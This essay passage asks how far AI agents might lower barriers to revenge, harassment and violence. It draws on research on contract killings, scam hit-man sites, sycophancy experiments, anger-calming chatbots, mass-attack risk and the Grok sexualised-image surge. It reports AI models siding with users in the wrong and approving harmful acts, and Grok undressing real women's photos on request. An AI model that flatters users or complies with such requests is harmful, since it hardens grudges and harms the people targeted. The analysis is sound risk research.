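People who use a machine to harm someone risk less damage to their reputation if others blame the machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was a human for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. Afterwards, participants could raise or lower the payment of the person who had made this decision for them by up to €4.

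When the algorithm failed, the person who had relied on it received €0.44 more on average than someone who had failed without help. When a human agent failed, the difference was €0.10 and not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. The first difference was barely significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers did not report a test of whether it was larger than the second. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that test, so chance could easily explain the contrast. The failures were also honest mistakes on a puzzle. Although the paper describes the result as relief from guilt, the experiment measured how others treated the person who delegated, not how guilty that person felt.

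*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests the opposite. When a team caused a morally bad outcome, people held its human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This seems closer to what would happen to the employee. If an AI agent sent false accusations on his instructions, few people would attribute the grudge against the manager to the software.

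Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly, or cooperated better, when they acted through an agent they had programmed or chosen in advance. One explanation is that they had committed to a plan and could not react emotionally to each move. But if someone gave his orders while furious, the agent could keep following them after he had calmed down.

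### Hiring a killer

Contract killing is the clearest case of violence that one person orders and another carries out. *Contract Killings in Australia* (Mouzos and Venditto, 2003) covers cases from mid-1989 to mid-2002 with 163 intended victims, 69 of whom died. Completed contract killings made up only about 2% of Australian homicides.

The 94 survivors were the targets of 77 plots. In 75 of these, a witness or informant alerted the police, and the records of the other two do not specify how the police found out. In about half of the plots, the police followed up with an undercover operation. When an officer poses as the killer, the organiser may describe his motive and plan in detail without realising he is confessing.

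Whether the victim survived depended heavily on the motive. The table leaves out 32 victims of plots with unknown or other motives.

| Motive | Intended victims | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Other domestic disputes | 11 | 91% |
| End of a relationship | 31 | 90% |
| Silencing a witness | 22 | 77% |
| Money | 26 | 65% |
| Revenge | 16 | 38% |
| Drugs | 10 | 30% |
| Organised crime | 15 | 0% |

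People in organised crime seldom inform on each other, because they are often guilty themselves and afraid of being killed. A husband who wants his wife dead may have to ask an acquaintance who has no such reason to keep quiet. Revenge is the motive most like the employee's, and ten of the 16 intended victims in revenge cases died, so needing a human accomplice is far from a reliable safeguard. But these figures do not show how often such plots succeed. If an acquaintance refuses and tells nobody, the police have nothing to record, so accomplices probably prevent more killings than the figures suggest. The police may also mistake some contract killings for accidents or ordinary murders.

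Accomplices can also fail without betraying anyone. Mouzos and Venditto mention hired killers who forgot their weapon or went to the wrong address, and one who drowned while struggling with a victim who survived. They also describe the 1994 murder of a member of the New South Wales parliament. The court heard that earlier attempts had failed because the men hired were incompetent or could not bring themselves to kill him. Two accomplices later testified against the organiser in return for immunity.

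The outcome of a murder-for-hire plot can depend heavily on the police. Mouzos and Venditto summarise a study of 30 cases in Tennessee, in which most of those without an undercover officer ended in a murder or an attempt.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than trust. Organisers of the failed Australian plots offered an average of about A$16,500, and ten offered just A$5,000. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) cites research suggesting that amateurs carry out most contract murders in the United States. It also notes that each party could expose the other, for example if the customer gives the killer's name to the police. The customer may also pay and get nothing.

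### Fake hit-man websites

Websites that advertise killers appear to remove the need to trust an acquaintance. Roddy and Holt found 24 of these sites in 2018 and 2019, including 20 on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities and locations. The sites promised privacy and claimed links to the military or the mafia, and their basic prices were higher than earlier estimates of what killers charged offline. According to The Hustle's *‘Hitmen’ for hire invade the dark web*, nobody has linked any of the 24 to a murder.

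Hackers exposed the customers of one such site, Besa Mafia, which was a scam. SiliconANGLE's *Hacker leaks data from darknet hitman website* (2016) reports that the first leak contained 250 user accounts, 38 orders and more than 2,000 messages. Ormsby's *The Little Texas Hit that Wasn't* adds that most customers stopped after their first enquiries, while a few paid tens of thousands of dollars. The site also attracted people who were investigating it, so some accounts may not have belonged to people who wanted someone killed.

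The customers' grudges were mostly ordinary. Vice's *The alleged scammers behind the most notorious murder for hire site* describes husbands who ordered their wives' deaths and people who wanted a business partner killed. One man had lost money on a betting site and named as his target the customer service worker who had not refunded him.

Estimates of the number of orders vary widely. Vice mentions thousands over the years, at a typical price of $5,000 to $20,000. In *Kill List*, a talk on his investigation of the site, the journalist Carl Miller counts more than 175 murder orders that his team disclosed. Cybercrime Magazine's *How a British journalist exposed a hitman for hire website* (2025) relays an estimate that the site took over £400,000 from the people behind about 175 orders. That is around £2,300 an order, well below the typical price, so many customers probably paid only part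 of it or nothing. Vice may have counted every order, including unpaid ones.

The main reason few deaths followed is that the site had no killers to send. Its customers could still be dangerous. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Debunking Online Hitmen* describes a man whom prosecutors charged with murdering his wife after no one carried out his order, and a woman who asked a neighbour to kill for her after a site had cheated her. Both are examples of displacement. Miller's investigation led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions, although he recalls that police sometimes did not take his team seriously.

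The sites also give a rough idea of how many people will order a killing when it looks anonymous and requires no violence of their own. Even several thousand orders from around the world would be very few compared with the 8.7 million American adults who seriously think about shooting someone in a year. But the low number is not evidence that conscience held those adults back, because most of them had probably never heard of the sites, and others would have suspected a scam or been unable to pay.

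### From small lies to violence

The jump in cheating from 5% to 85% almost certainly does not carry over to violence. Lying about a die is a petty offence that hurts nobody in particular, whereas many people would never consider killing. The tax experiment came slightly closer to harming someone, since the Red Cross lost money. People in it asked machines for only a little more cheating than they asked of humans, but they could give only written instructions. None of these experiments had both an identifiable victim and a machine that people could instruct as vaguely as they could with the dial.

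Vagueness also does little to help someone who wants a person dead, because he has to make that clear to whoever will do it. It could help more with attacks on a reputation. The employee might tell an agent to "make sure everyone knows what he's really like" and let it decide whether to exaggerate, invent a complaint or contact the manager's family. He could then tell himself that he had never asked for a lie.

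The relief from guilt probably matters most to people who feel uneasy about what they want to do. Someone who is convinced that his victim deserves to be harmed may already feel little guilt because of moral disengagement, and he may even want to take revenge in person. After trying the die-roll and tax tasks both ways, 74% of the participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. But they had no enemy to confront, so their preference may have had more to do with control or convenience.

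The difference between human and machine agents is more likely to carry over to violence. A machine has no conscience or fear of prison, so it will refuse a harmful request only if people have trained or instructed it to, or if another system blocks the request. More than half of the human agents refused to cheat fully over a few cents, and ordinary people would presumably refuse to help with an attack far more often. A machine that complied would therefore remove a stronger barrier to violence than it did to cheating in the experiments. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, so the machine might still expose its user.

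For physical violence, an AI agent that works only through a computer would still have to find a human accomplice, because it cannot hit anyone itself. That person could refuse, take the money and do nothing, or turn out to be a police officer.

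## Which of these barriers could AI agents lower?

In the worst case, the employee with a grudge would have an AI agent that never refuses him. It would take over most of the work of hurting his manager from a distance, but it would have much less effect on whether he wants to.

### Knowledge, planning and effort

The employee might forget his plan or miss the right moment, but an agent with access to his email and calendar would not. The agent could also write the plan and carry out any part that happens online.

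The agent's knowledge matters more for some harms than for others. It matters little for a nasty message, which anyone can write. Few people can break into a computer, though, and an agent could supply that skill, which the employee would otherwise need years to learn. For a physical attack, it could only give him instructions.

Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told the magazine Mother Jones that people can now put together in minutes a plan they once couldn't have made. Other practitioners told the magazine that high-risk cases involving chatbots were becoming more common. These impressions come from confidential investigations, which cover only people who have already worried someone. They don't show how many of these people would have managed to make their plans with a search engine.

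Of these barriers, an agent would probably lower the need for sustained effort the most. Suppose the employee wants to send his manager 20 anonymous messages over a month, and before each one there is a 10% chance that he gives up for good. He would have about a 12% chance of sending all 20 (0.9 to the power of 20), and would send about eight on average. If he instead told an agent once to send them all, with the same 10% chance of backing out beforehand, the chance of all 20 going out would be 90%. These numbers are invented, and he might become less likely to give up as he sends more messages. But an agent could still increase the harm without making him any angrier or more willing to start.

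The agent would not give him a weapon or put him in the same room as his manager. It might also expose him by mistake, for example by sending a single message from the wrong account. If websites respond to automated abuse with stricter identity checks, harassing someone by hand could become harder too.

### When the agent outlasts the anger

Most emotions pass within hours. For *Which emotions last longest and why*, Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014) asked 233 high-school students to recall recent episodes of 27 emotions, including anger. The median episode lasted two hours for the half who counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and five hours for the half who counted until they had fully recovered. Emotions that typically followed important events or came with a lot of brooding tended to last longer.

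Ill will towards a particular person lasts longer. *On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (McCullough, Root Luna and colleagues, 2010) followed 372 American undergraduates, most of whom had been wronged within the previous week. The students repeatedly reported how much they wanted revenge, how much they wanted to avoid the offender and how much goodwill they felt. Ill will fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and a logarithmic curve fitted the answers best. On such a curve, ill will falls by the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, so it drops as much between day 1 and day 8 as between day 8 and day 64.

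The employee's grudge may fade more slowly than this. Most of the offenders were partners or friends, and students forgave more when they still valued the relationship. The combined score also doesn't show how quickly the wish for revenge alone faded.

If a chatbot has only given the employee a plan, he has to carry out each step himself, and the harassment stops when he no longer wants revenge. But an agent that he sets to work on Monday night could still be sending his manager messages on Friday, after he has calmed down. To stop it, he has to remember that it is running and cancel it, which he may never get round to doing. The intention-action gap, which protected his manager when the employee had to do the work himself, could therefore keep the harassment going.

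An agent can also finish before its user calms down. A job that would have taken the employee a weekend might take an agent 20 minutes, well within the length of a typical emotional episode. If the job takes longer, he has a chance to cancel the remaining steps, whereas he could not take back a punch. There seems to be no experiment on how often people stop an agent once their anger has passed.

### Stating a goal without choosing the steps

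The employee can already hurt his manager from a distance by writing an anonymous letter. With an agent, he doesn't have to write the letter or even read it. He could set a goal, such as making his manager regret the promotion decision, and leave the agent to choose among a complaint, a rumour and a threat. People in the die-roll experiments did something similar when they turned a dial towards profit.

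Moral rules would still stop many people. If Wikström is right that most people never consider violence an option, those people would never order an agent to commit it, even an obedient one.

An agent could even strengthen the employee's restraint by asking what he means. If it asked whether he wanted it to invent an accusation, he would have to decide whether to lie, as he would if he wrote the letter himself.

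### No accomplice to refuse

An agent without safeguards would neither refuse nor go to the police, as a human accomplice might.

Even with an agent, a false complaint does little damage unless someone believes it, and a personnel officer may check it first. An agent that contacts 30 colleagues instead of three also creates more witnesses, any of whom might recognise a detail that only the employee knew.

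The employee might also talk to the agent about his grudge, as he would to a friend. The agent may tell him he is right when a friend might have said he was overreacting.

### Experiments on flattering AI

AI systems tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

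The team also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. The typical model clearly approved or disapproved of only about 1,400 of them. Of these clear answers, 47% were approvals, so the typical model explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all the statements.

Three experiments tested how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to an AI system for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers instructed the system either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

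| Supportive compared with critical AI | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversations, people were 25% more certain they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

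Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to the effect. A friend who always takes the employee's side could therefore harden him as much as a flattering AI does. The AI may still be the greater problem, because it agrees more often than people do and is available all night.

Every participant received either support or criticism, so the support may have hardened people, the criticism may have softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, explains that the live experiment used fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. The experiments also did not measure desire for revenge, which is very different from being unwilling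 to apologise.

Two later papers suggest that flattery alone does less damage. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's point of view. This result and Cheng's could both be right, since a person can refuse to apologise without blaming the other side more.

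In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with an AI before making their final choice, while others did not talk to an AI at all. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Even a version that the researchers made more flattering did not push them significantly further apart than they would have been without AI.

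Of 249 researchers in the field whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly expected AI advice to drive the choices apart. One likely explanation for the result is that the AI still mentioned facts and objections that people had missed. But the participants weren't angry with anyone, and someone with a grudge may ignore objections that an investor would welcome.

A flattering AI therefore probably leaves people less conciliatory than a critical adviser would, but it may leave them no worse off than if they had no adviser. Its effect on the employee depends largely on whether he would otherwise have talked to his sister.

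Ibrahim's team also tested whether flattering AI competes with friends and relatives. In an experiment with 592 people, those who discussed a personal problem with a flattering AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough than those who used a neutral one. In a separate three-week study, users of the flattering AI became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. These effects are small, but if the employee feels that he has talked his grudge through with an AI, he may never tell his sister about it.

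Warning people that an AI may flatter them doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI less than people who saw no banner, but they were not significantly less sure they were right, nor significantly more willing to make amends.

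Changing the models may work better. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as finding sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. Anthropic also reports that its Opus 4.7 model showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. These figures come from the company's own automatic classifier, but they suggest that the rates in the older models Cheng tested may not apply to newer ones.

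### AI that calms people down

AI can also help people control their anger. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 working Americans to describe a recent event at work that had made them angry. Each then talked with a version of GPT-4o instructed to help them see the event differently. Their average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale.

Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed it was a human expert. Some conversations also included messages that acknowledged the participant's feelings and claimed to share them.

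| Average fall in anger | Without acknowledging feelings | Acknowledging feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew it was an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Participants believed it was a person | 1.24 | 1.49 |

A system can acknowledge someone's anger without making it worse, as long as it also offers them another way to see what happened. For example, it can say "I can see why that hurt" without telling them they were right to threaten the other person.

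However, the study had no comparison group that simply waited. Participants had just written at least 80 words about the event, which may have stirred up their anger, and some of that anger would probably have faded anyway. The researchers had also told the AI to calm people down, an instruction missing from an agent that the employee has told to plan his revenge.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Using a Digital Parenting Intervention to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence* reports interviews with parents in South Africa and Jamaica who had used a chatbot that taught them to handle conflict. One man said he had learned to leave the room for a few minutes to cool down, and so avoided hitting his partner. Interviews can't show that the chatbot caused the change, but other research on self-control supports this kind of delay.

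### Anonymity and records

If a company hosts an AI agent, it may have a record of a user's instructions, when he gave them and what the agent did next, even though he may feel, alone at a keyboard, that nobody can see what he asks. These records could contain his exact words, whereas a human accomplice could only testify from memory.

The records are more useful for solving a crime than for preventing one. Mother Jones reports that only the companies that run chatbots can access most conversations, which they may give to the police voluntarily or under legal compulsion. Accounts that businesses buy for their staff are harder to monitor. An industry source told the magazine that AI companies often promise to examine these accounts only in exceptional circumstances, such as after a subpoena. If the employee planned his revenge on a work account, quite possibly nobody would notice until after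 he had acted.

If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no AI company would have a record of his instructions. His messages would still pass through an email provider or a website that may keep records. His motive could also help identify him, since the manager can probably name the few people who hate him.

Whether any of this deters him depends on what he believes. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told the magazine that technical information from a chatbot gives some people a feeling "of getting away with something". An agent could therefore make the employee less afraid of being caught without making him any less likely to be caught. If he knew about the records, using the agent might make him more afraid, because he would be leaving written evidence of his intentions with a company.

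### How the harms compare

The table covers eight kinds of harm and assumes that an agent without safeguards has already done everything a computer can do. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each barrier, since nobody has measured them directly. Conscience could stop a person from causing any of these harms, so the table lists only the other inner restraints.

| Harm | Practical obstacles left | Inner restraint left, besides conscience | Who could still prevent or limit it | Risk of being caught |
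|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Almost none | Little | The target or a website, by blocking messages | Moderate, since the target may guess who it is |
| Impersonation | Identity checks, where they exist | Little | Anyone who contacts the real person | Moderate |
| Exposure of private data | Getting hold of the data | Little | Websites that remove it, often too late | High if few people had the data |
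| False reports | Making the story believable | Little | Officials who check it | Moderate, and higher if they suspect a lie |
| Financial sabotage | Identity checks and access to accounts | Little | Bank staff | High, since payments leave records |
| Computer intrusion | The target's defences | Little | Security staff | Depends on the defences |
| Physical assault or killing | A weapon, if he wants one, and reaching a victim who may resist | Fear and aversion to the act | Friends, bystanders and the victim | High |
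| Mass attack | Getting weapons and reaching the place | Fear and aversion to the act | Relatives, sellers and others who notice preparations | High, but a weak deterrent to those who expect to die |

AI agents could lower the barriers to purely digital revenge the most, because a computer can do nearly all of it. Harassment was never difficult, but it took time and persistence, and an agent can supply both. A threat assessor described a similar case to Mother Jones, in which a person got round a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly and sent it to the victims from many email accounts. Harassment is also less serious than violence, so more people can excuse it to themselves, and moral rules protect victims less.

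Most people with a grudge have never been able to break into a computer system, however persistent they were, so an agent could give them a new option. But the victim's defences can still stop the agent, whereas a hostile message only has to reach the victim. Financial sabotage by an aggrieved employee is similar, because banks already check for fraud by more skilled strangers.

False reports are an exception to the distinction between digital and physical harm. If an agent reports that someone is dangerous and armed police believe it, they may put him in physical danger without knowing that they are carrying out another person's revenge. The agent then has accomplices who will refuse only if they discover the lie.

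AI agents could do the least to lower the barriers to killing someone face to face. An agent could help with planning, but the employee would still have to go to his manager, overcome his fear and aversion, and attack a man who might fight back, possibly in front of witnesses. Most of the Chinese pupils who had thought about murder reported no plan, so they were not looking for help with planning. The employee would be more dangerous if he had already decided to kill and lacked only a workable plan.

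A mass attack usually takes more preparation than a killing in a quarrel, so there is more for an agent to help with. Fear of punishment does little to stop attackers who expect to die, so it is especially important that other people have a chance to notice the warning signs. Threat assessors rely on attackers' tendency to reveal their plans beforehand, which they call leakage. If an attacker confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, the warning may exist only in a company's records, where nobody who knows him will see it.

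## How much more harm would lower barriers bring?

The number of people who attempt a killing equals the number who hold a grudge multiplied by the share who get past each later stage:

attempts = people with a grudge × share who think of killing × share of those who plan × share of planners who prepare × share of preparers who make an attempt

Nobody has measured how many people with a grudge think of killing, so this example starts with people who already do. In the survey by Su and colleagues, out of every 10,000 Chinese pupils, about 990 reported thinking of murder, 280 planning it, 130 preparing for it and 60 attempting it. If everyone who prepared had also planned, about 46% of planners went on to prepare. If AI agents raised that share to 60% and changed nothing else, 168 pupils would prepare. If 46% of those pupils then attempted murder, the same share as in the survey, there would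 be about 78 attempts instead of 60, a rise of 29%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 60% is invented and the pupils' reports of attempts are unreliable. The table shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions.

| Out of 10,000 pupils | As reported | Easier preparation | Easier preparation, but the added people are half as likely to go on | Preparation and attempt both rise to 60% |
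|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Prepare | 130 | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Attempt | 60 | 78 | 69 | 101 |
| Rise in attempts | – | 29% | 15% | 68% |

The 29% may be too high because the 38 additional pupils who prepare would otherwise have given up. They are probably less determined than the rest, and a larger share of them may stop before an attempt.

Some people also act without planning, the stage that an agent would make easier. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, found that 23.5% of those who had both thought about suicide and attempted it had not planned the attempt. If the same share of attacks on other people were unplanned and an agent made no difference to them, the rise would be about 22%.

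On the other hand, an agent could make several stages easier at once, and the effects would multiply. The model also counts how many people act, not how many acts they commit. If someone uses an agent to send 20 threats instead of two, the count stays the same, but his victim is much worse off.

Some stages also leave more room than others for an increase in attempts. If every planner went on to prepare, attempts would slightly more than double. If everyone who thought about murder made a plan, attempts would rise three and a half times. But most people who think about murder without making a plan probably don't want to kill anyone, so better tools would make little difference to them.

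### When one more attacker is enough

If an AI agent made harassment or assault 29% more common, the damage would be serious but limited. With a weapon that could kill millions, one more attacker could cause a catastrophe. The best-known arguments for alarm are about harm on this scale.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He argues that there is a small chance that hatred, delusion, curiosity or revenge for a perceived injustice would lead any given person to do it, so in a large enough population somebody will. Bostrom calls people who would help destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Even if only one person in ten million belonged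 to this group, a weapon available to a billion people would be available to 100 such people.

He hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crime and acting together. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

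A very destructive weapon could cause a catastrophe without being very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but one success would be enough for a catastrophe if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions. Bostrom does not argue that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

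In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that the ability to kill on a huge scale and the wish to do so rarely go together. Someone who could make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill and the discipline. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to his victims and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But an AI system that could guide the loner through every step would give him the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

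In a hypothetical population of a million, 1,000 people have the skill to carry out a mass attack, and one in 100,000 of them would be willing to. Among the other 999,000, one in 10,000 would be willing. At first, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.01. If AI gives everyone the skill, that number rises to about 100. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, although the number of people with the skill has grown only a thousandfold.

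By this reasoning, a simple projection could be too low. CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?*, a web page meant to raise awareness of AI misuse, has an illustration in which the number of people able to cause serious harm rises from 200,000 in 2026 to 1.5 million in 2028. It assumes that a constant 0.001% of them would do so, which means the number of attackers rises from two to 15. If Amodei is right, that percentage should rise as less skilled people gain the ability, though it should fall if the newly able people aren't interested. CivAI gives no evidence for the 0.001%, so the illustration is useful for explaining the argument but not for predicting the number of attackers.

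Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim that skilled people seldom want to attack. He replies that when an attack requires skill, successful attackers will be skilled even if skilled people seldom want to attack. He predicts that less able people would begin to attack if skill stopped mattering, as they already do in school shootings. The reply is logically sound, but it makes his claim hard to check, because most people who wanted to attack but lacked the skill left no record.

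The argument applies less to the employee with a grudge, who has always been able to hit his manager or send him abuse.

### Why the increase might be small

Amodei also says the best objection to his own view is that violent people may not use AI this way even if they could. A biological attack might infect the attacker, who could not easily aim it at particular people. It doesn't fit the military-style fantasies many violent people have. It could also take months, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have.

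Amodei adds that styles of mass murder seem to come and go like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change. If killers choose their methods largely by imitation, they may leave many available methods unused. He still thinks this is weak protection, because fashions change, ideological terrorists can be very patient, and a single attack could kill millions.

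The work of Wikström, Collins and Zimring gives other reasons to expect little change in ordinary killings. Most people may never consider violence, fear may hold back many who do, and an agent would be of little use to someone who grabs a weapon during an argument.

If a fifth of American shootings are planned, which is a guess, and AI agents increased those by 29%, total shootings would rise by about 6%. A 6% increase in the 116,000 emergency visits for gun assaults in 2023 would be about 7,000 more visits a year.

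Felson and Clarke's work on opportunity is less reassuring, since easier crimes may attract new offenders, but their clearest examples are not about murder.

Earlier information technologies did not clearly increase killing. By 2010, most American households had internet access, which made it much easier to look up weapons and home addresses. Yet the homicide rate that year, 4.8 per 100,000, was about half the rate of the early 1990s. This is weak evidence, because policing, drug markets and much else changed over the same period, and killings might have fallen further without the internet. It also may not apply to AI agents, which would do much more for their users than a search engine does.

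Potential victims can use AI too. The manager could use it to filter out abusive messages, and his bank could use it to spot a suspicious transfer. Amodei thinks that in computer security, defenders may be able to keep up with attackers. He is much more pessimistic about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccines and treatment.

Bostrom's critics accept different parts of his argument. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković takes the danger seriously but proposes using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people who would want such destruction. In the stage model, deradicalisation would mean fewer people start out, so it would help regardless of the method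 they might have chosen.

The sceptics are probably right that AI agents would not greatly increase killings that begin as quarrels. Their evidence is less relevant to mass attacks, because homicide rates could stay low for decades before one catastrophic attack. The evidence is also mostly about violence, so we can learn little from it about harm that a person can do entirely online.

### Sexualised fake images

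AI has already made it far easier to create and spread sexualised fake images of real people. People used to have to find a suitable program, get a photograph of the victim, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reduced these four steps to one. A user of the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in public.

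Removing several small obstacles at once could have a large effect. If half of the people who reached each of the three steps that disappeared had given up there, eight times as many would now end up with such an image.

The actual increase in images was larger. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted over 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that just over three million were sexualised images of men, women or children, including more than 23,000 of children. Its definition covered images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would include a picture of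 Musk in a bikini that he shared himself.

For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. A video usually takes more work than a still image, but the forum had built its collection over years, so the difference in scale is still remarkable.

By lowering the effort required, Grok's editing feature made the surge possible, but publicity and a famous person's example seem to have set it off. xAI had introduced the feature earlier in December, and users were already asking Grok to undress people, but Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to 31 December, the day Musk shared the picture of himself. Bostrom similarly expects people to be more likely to take a destructive action once everyone has heard of it.

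A fourteenfold rise in images doesn't mean that 14 times as many people made them, because one user can ask for hundreds. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that only six of the 20 most prolific users had joined in 2025, and that several of the others had older accounts. The Centre's researchers had suspected that heavy users had opened new accounts to avoid being held responsible. Many people were evidently willing to make these requests in public, though some may have felt safe behind a false name.

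The share of sexualised images fell sharply after X restricted the feature.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) | 53% |
| 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | About 65% |
| 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) | At least 41% |
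| 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) | Below 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request (Fontana and colleagues) | About 3% |

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit, gives the best comparison because it uses the same measure before and after the change. The 3% is not directly comparable because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition.

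It is hard to tell which restriction worked. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January and announced a ban on sexualised edits of real people about a week later. In between, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator opened an investigation. Some users may also have lost interest. Still, Conger and colleagues note that the total number of images dropped significantly after X began charging for the feature. This suggests that even a modest fee deterred many people.

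The restrictions also left gaps. Grok's own website and app kept producing sexual images, some far more explicit than those on X. On X, Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Fontana and colleagues found sexualised fakes in about 1,500 of about 50,000 sampled conversations, and such images appeared throughout the five weeks they studied.

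A legal ban seems to have done less. Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, studied three forums where people made these images and found that a new American rule did not suppress activity. This fits the earlier evidence that obstacles can work when the threat of punishment does not, although the forums probably attract more committed users than X does.

The Grok episode shows that the effect of lower barriers can be many times larger than 29% when the act takes seconds and many people see it as a joke. But it is an imperfect guide to what people with grudges would do, because private individuals made up only 22.7% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified. Many of the others were celebrities or online performers whom the user had probably never met. Sexual interest, amusement and a wish to humiliate women in general could explain much of the demand. Like making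 these images, the employee's anonymous campaign against his manager would take little effort or courage, but killing the manager would take more of both.

### Does AI also create grudges?

So far, we have assumed that the number of people with a grudge stays fixed. If AI increased that number by 10%, and the additional people were as likely as the others to attempt violence, attempts would rise by 10% even if every barrier stayed in place.

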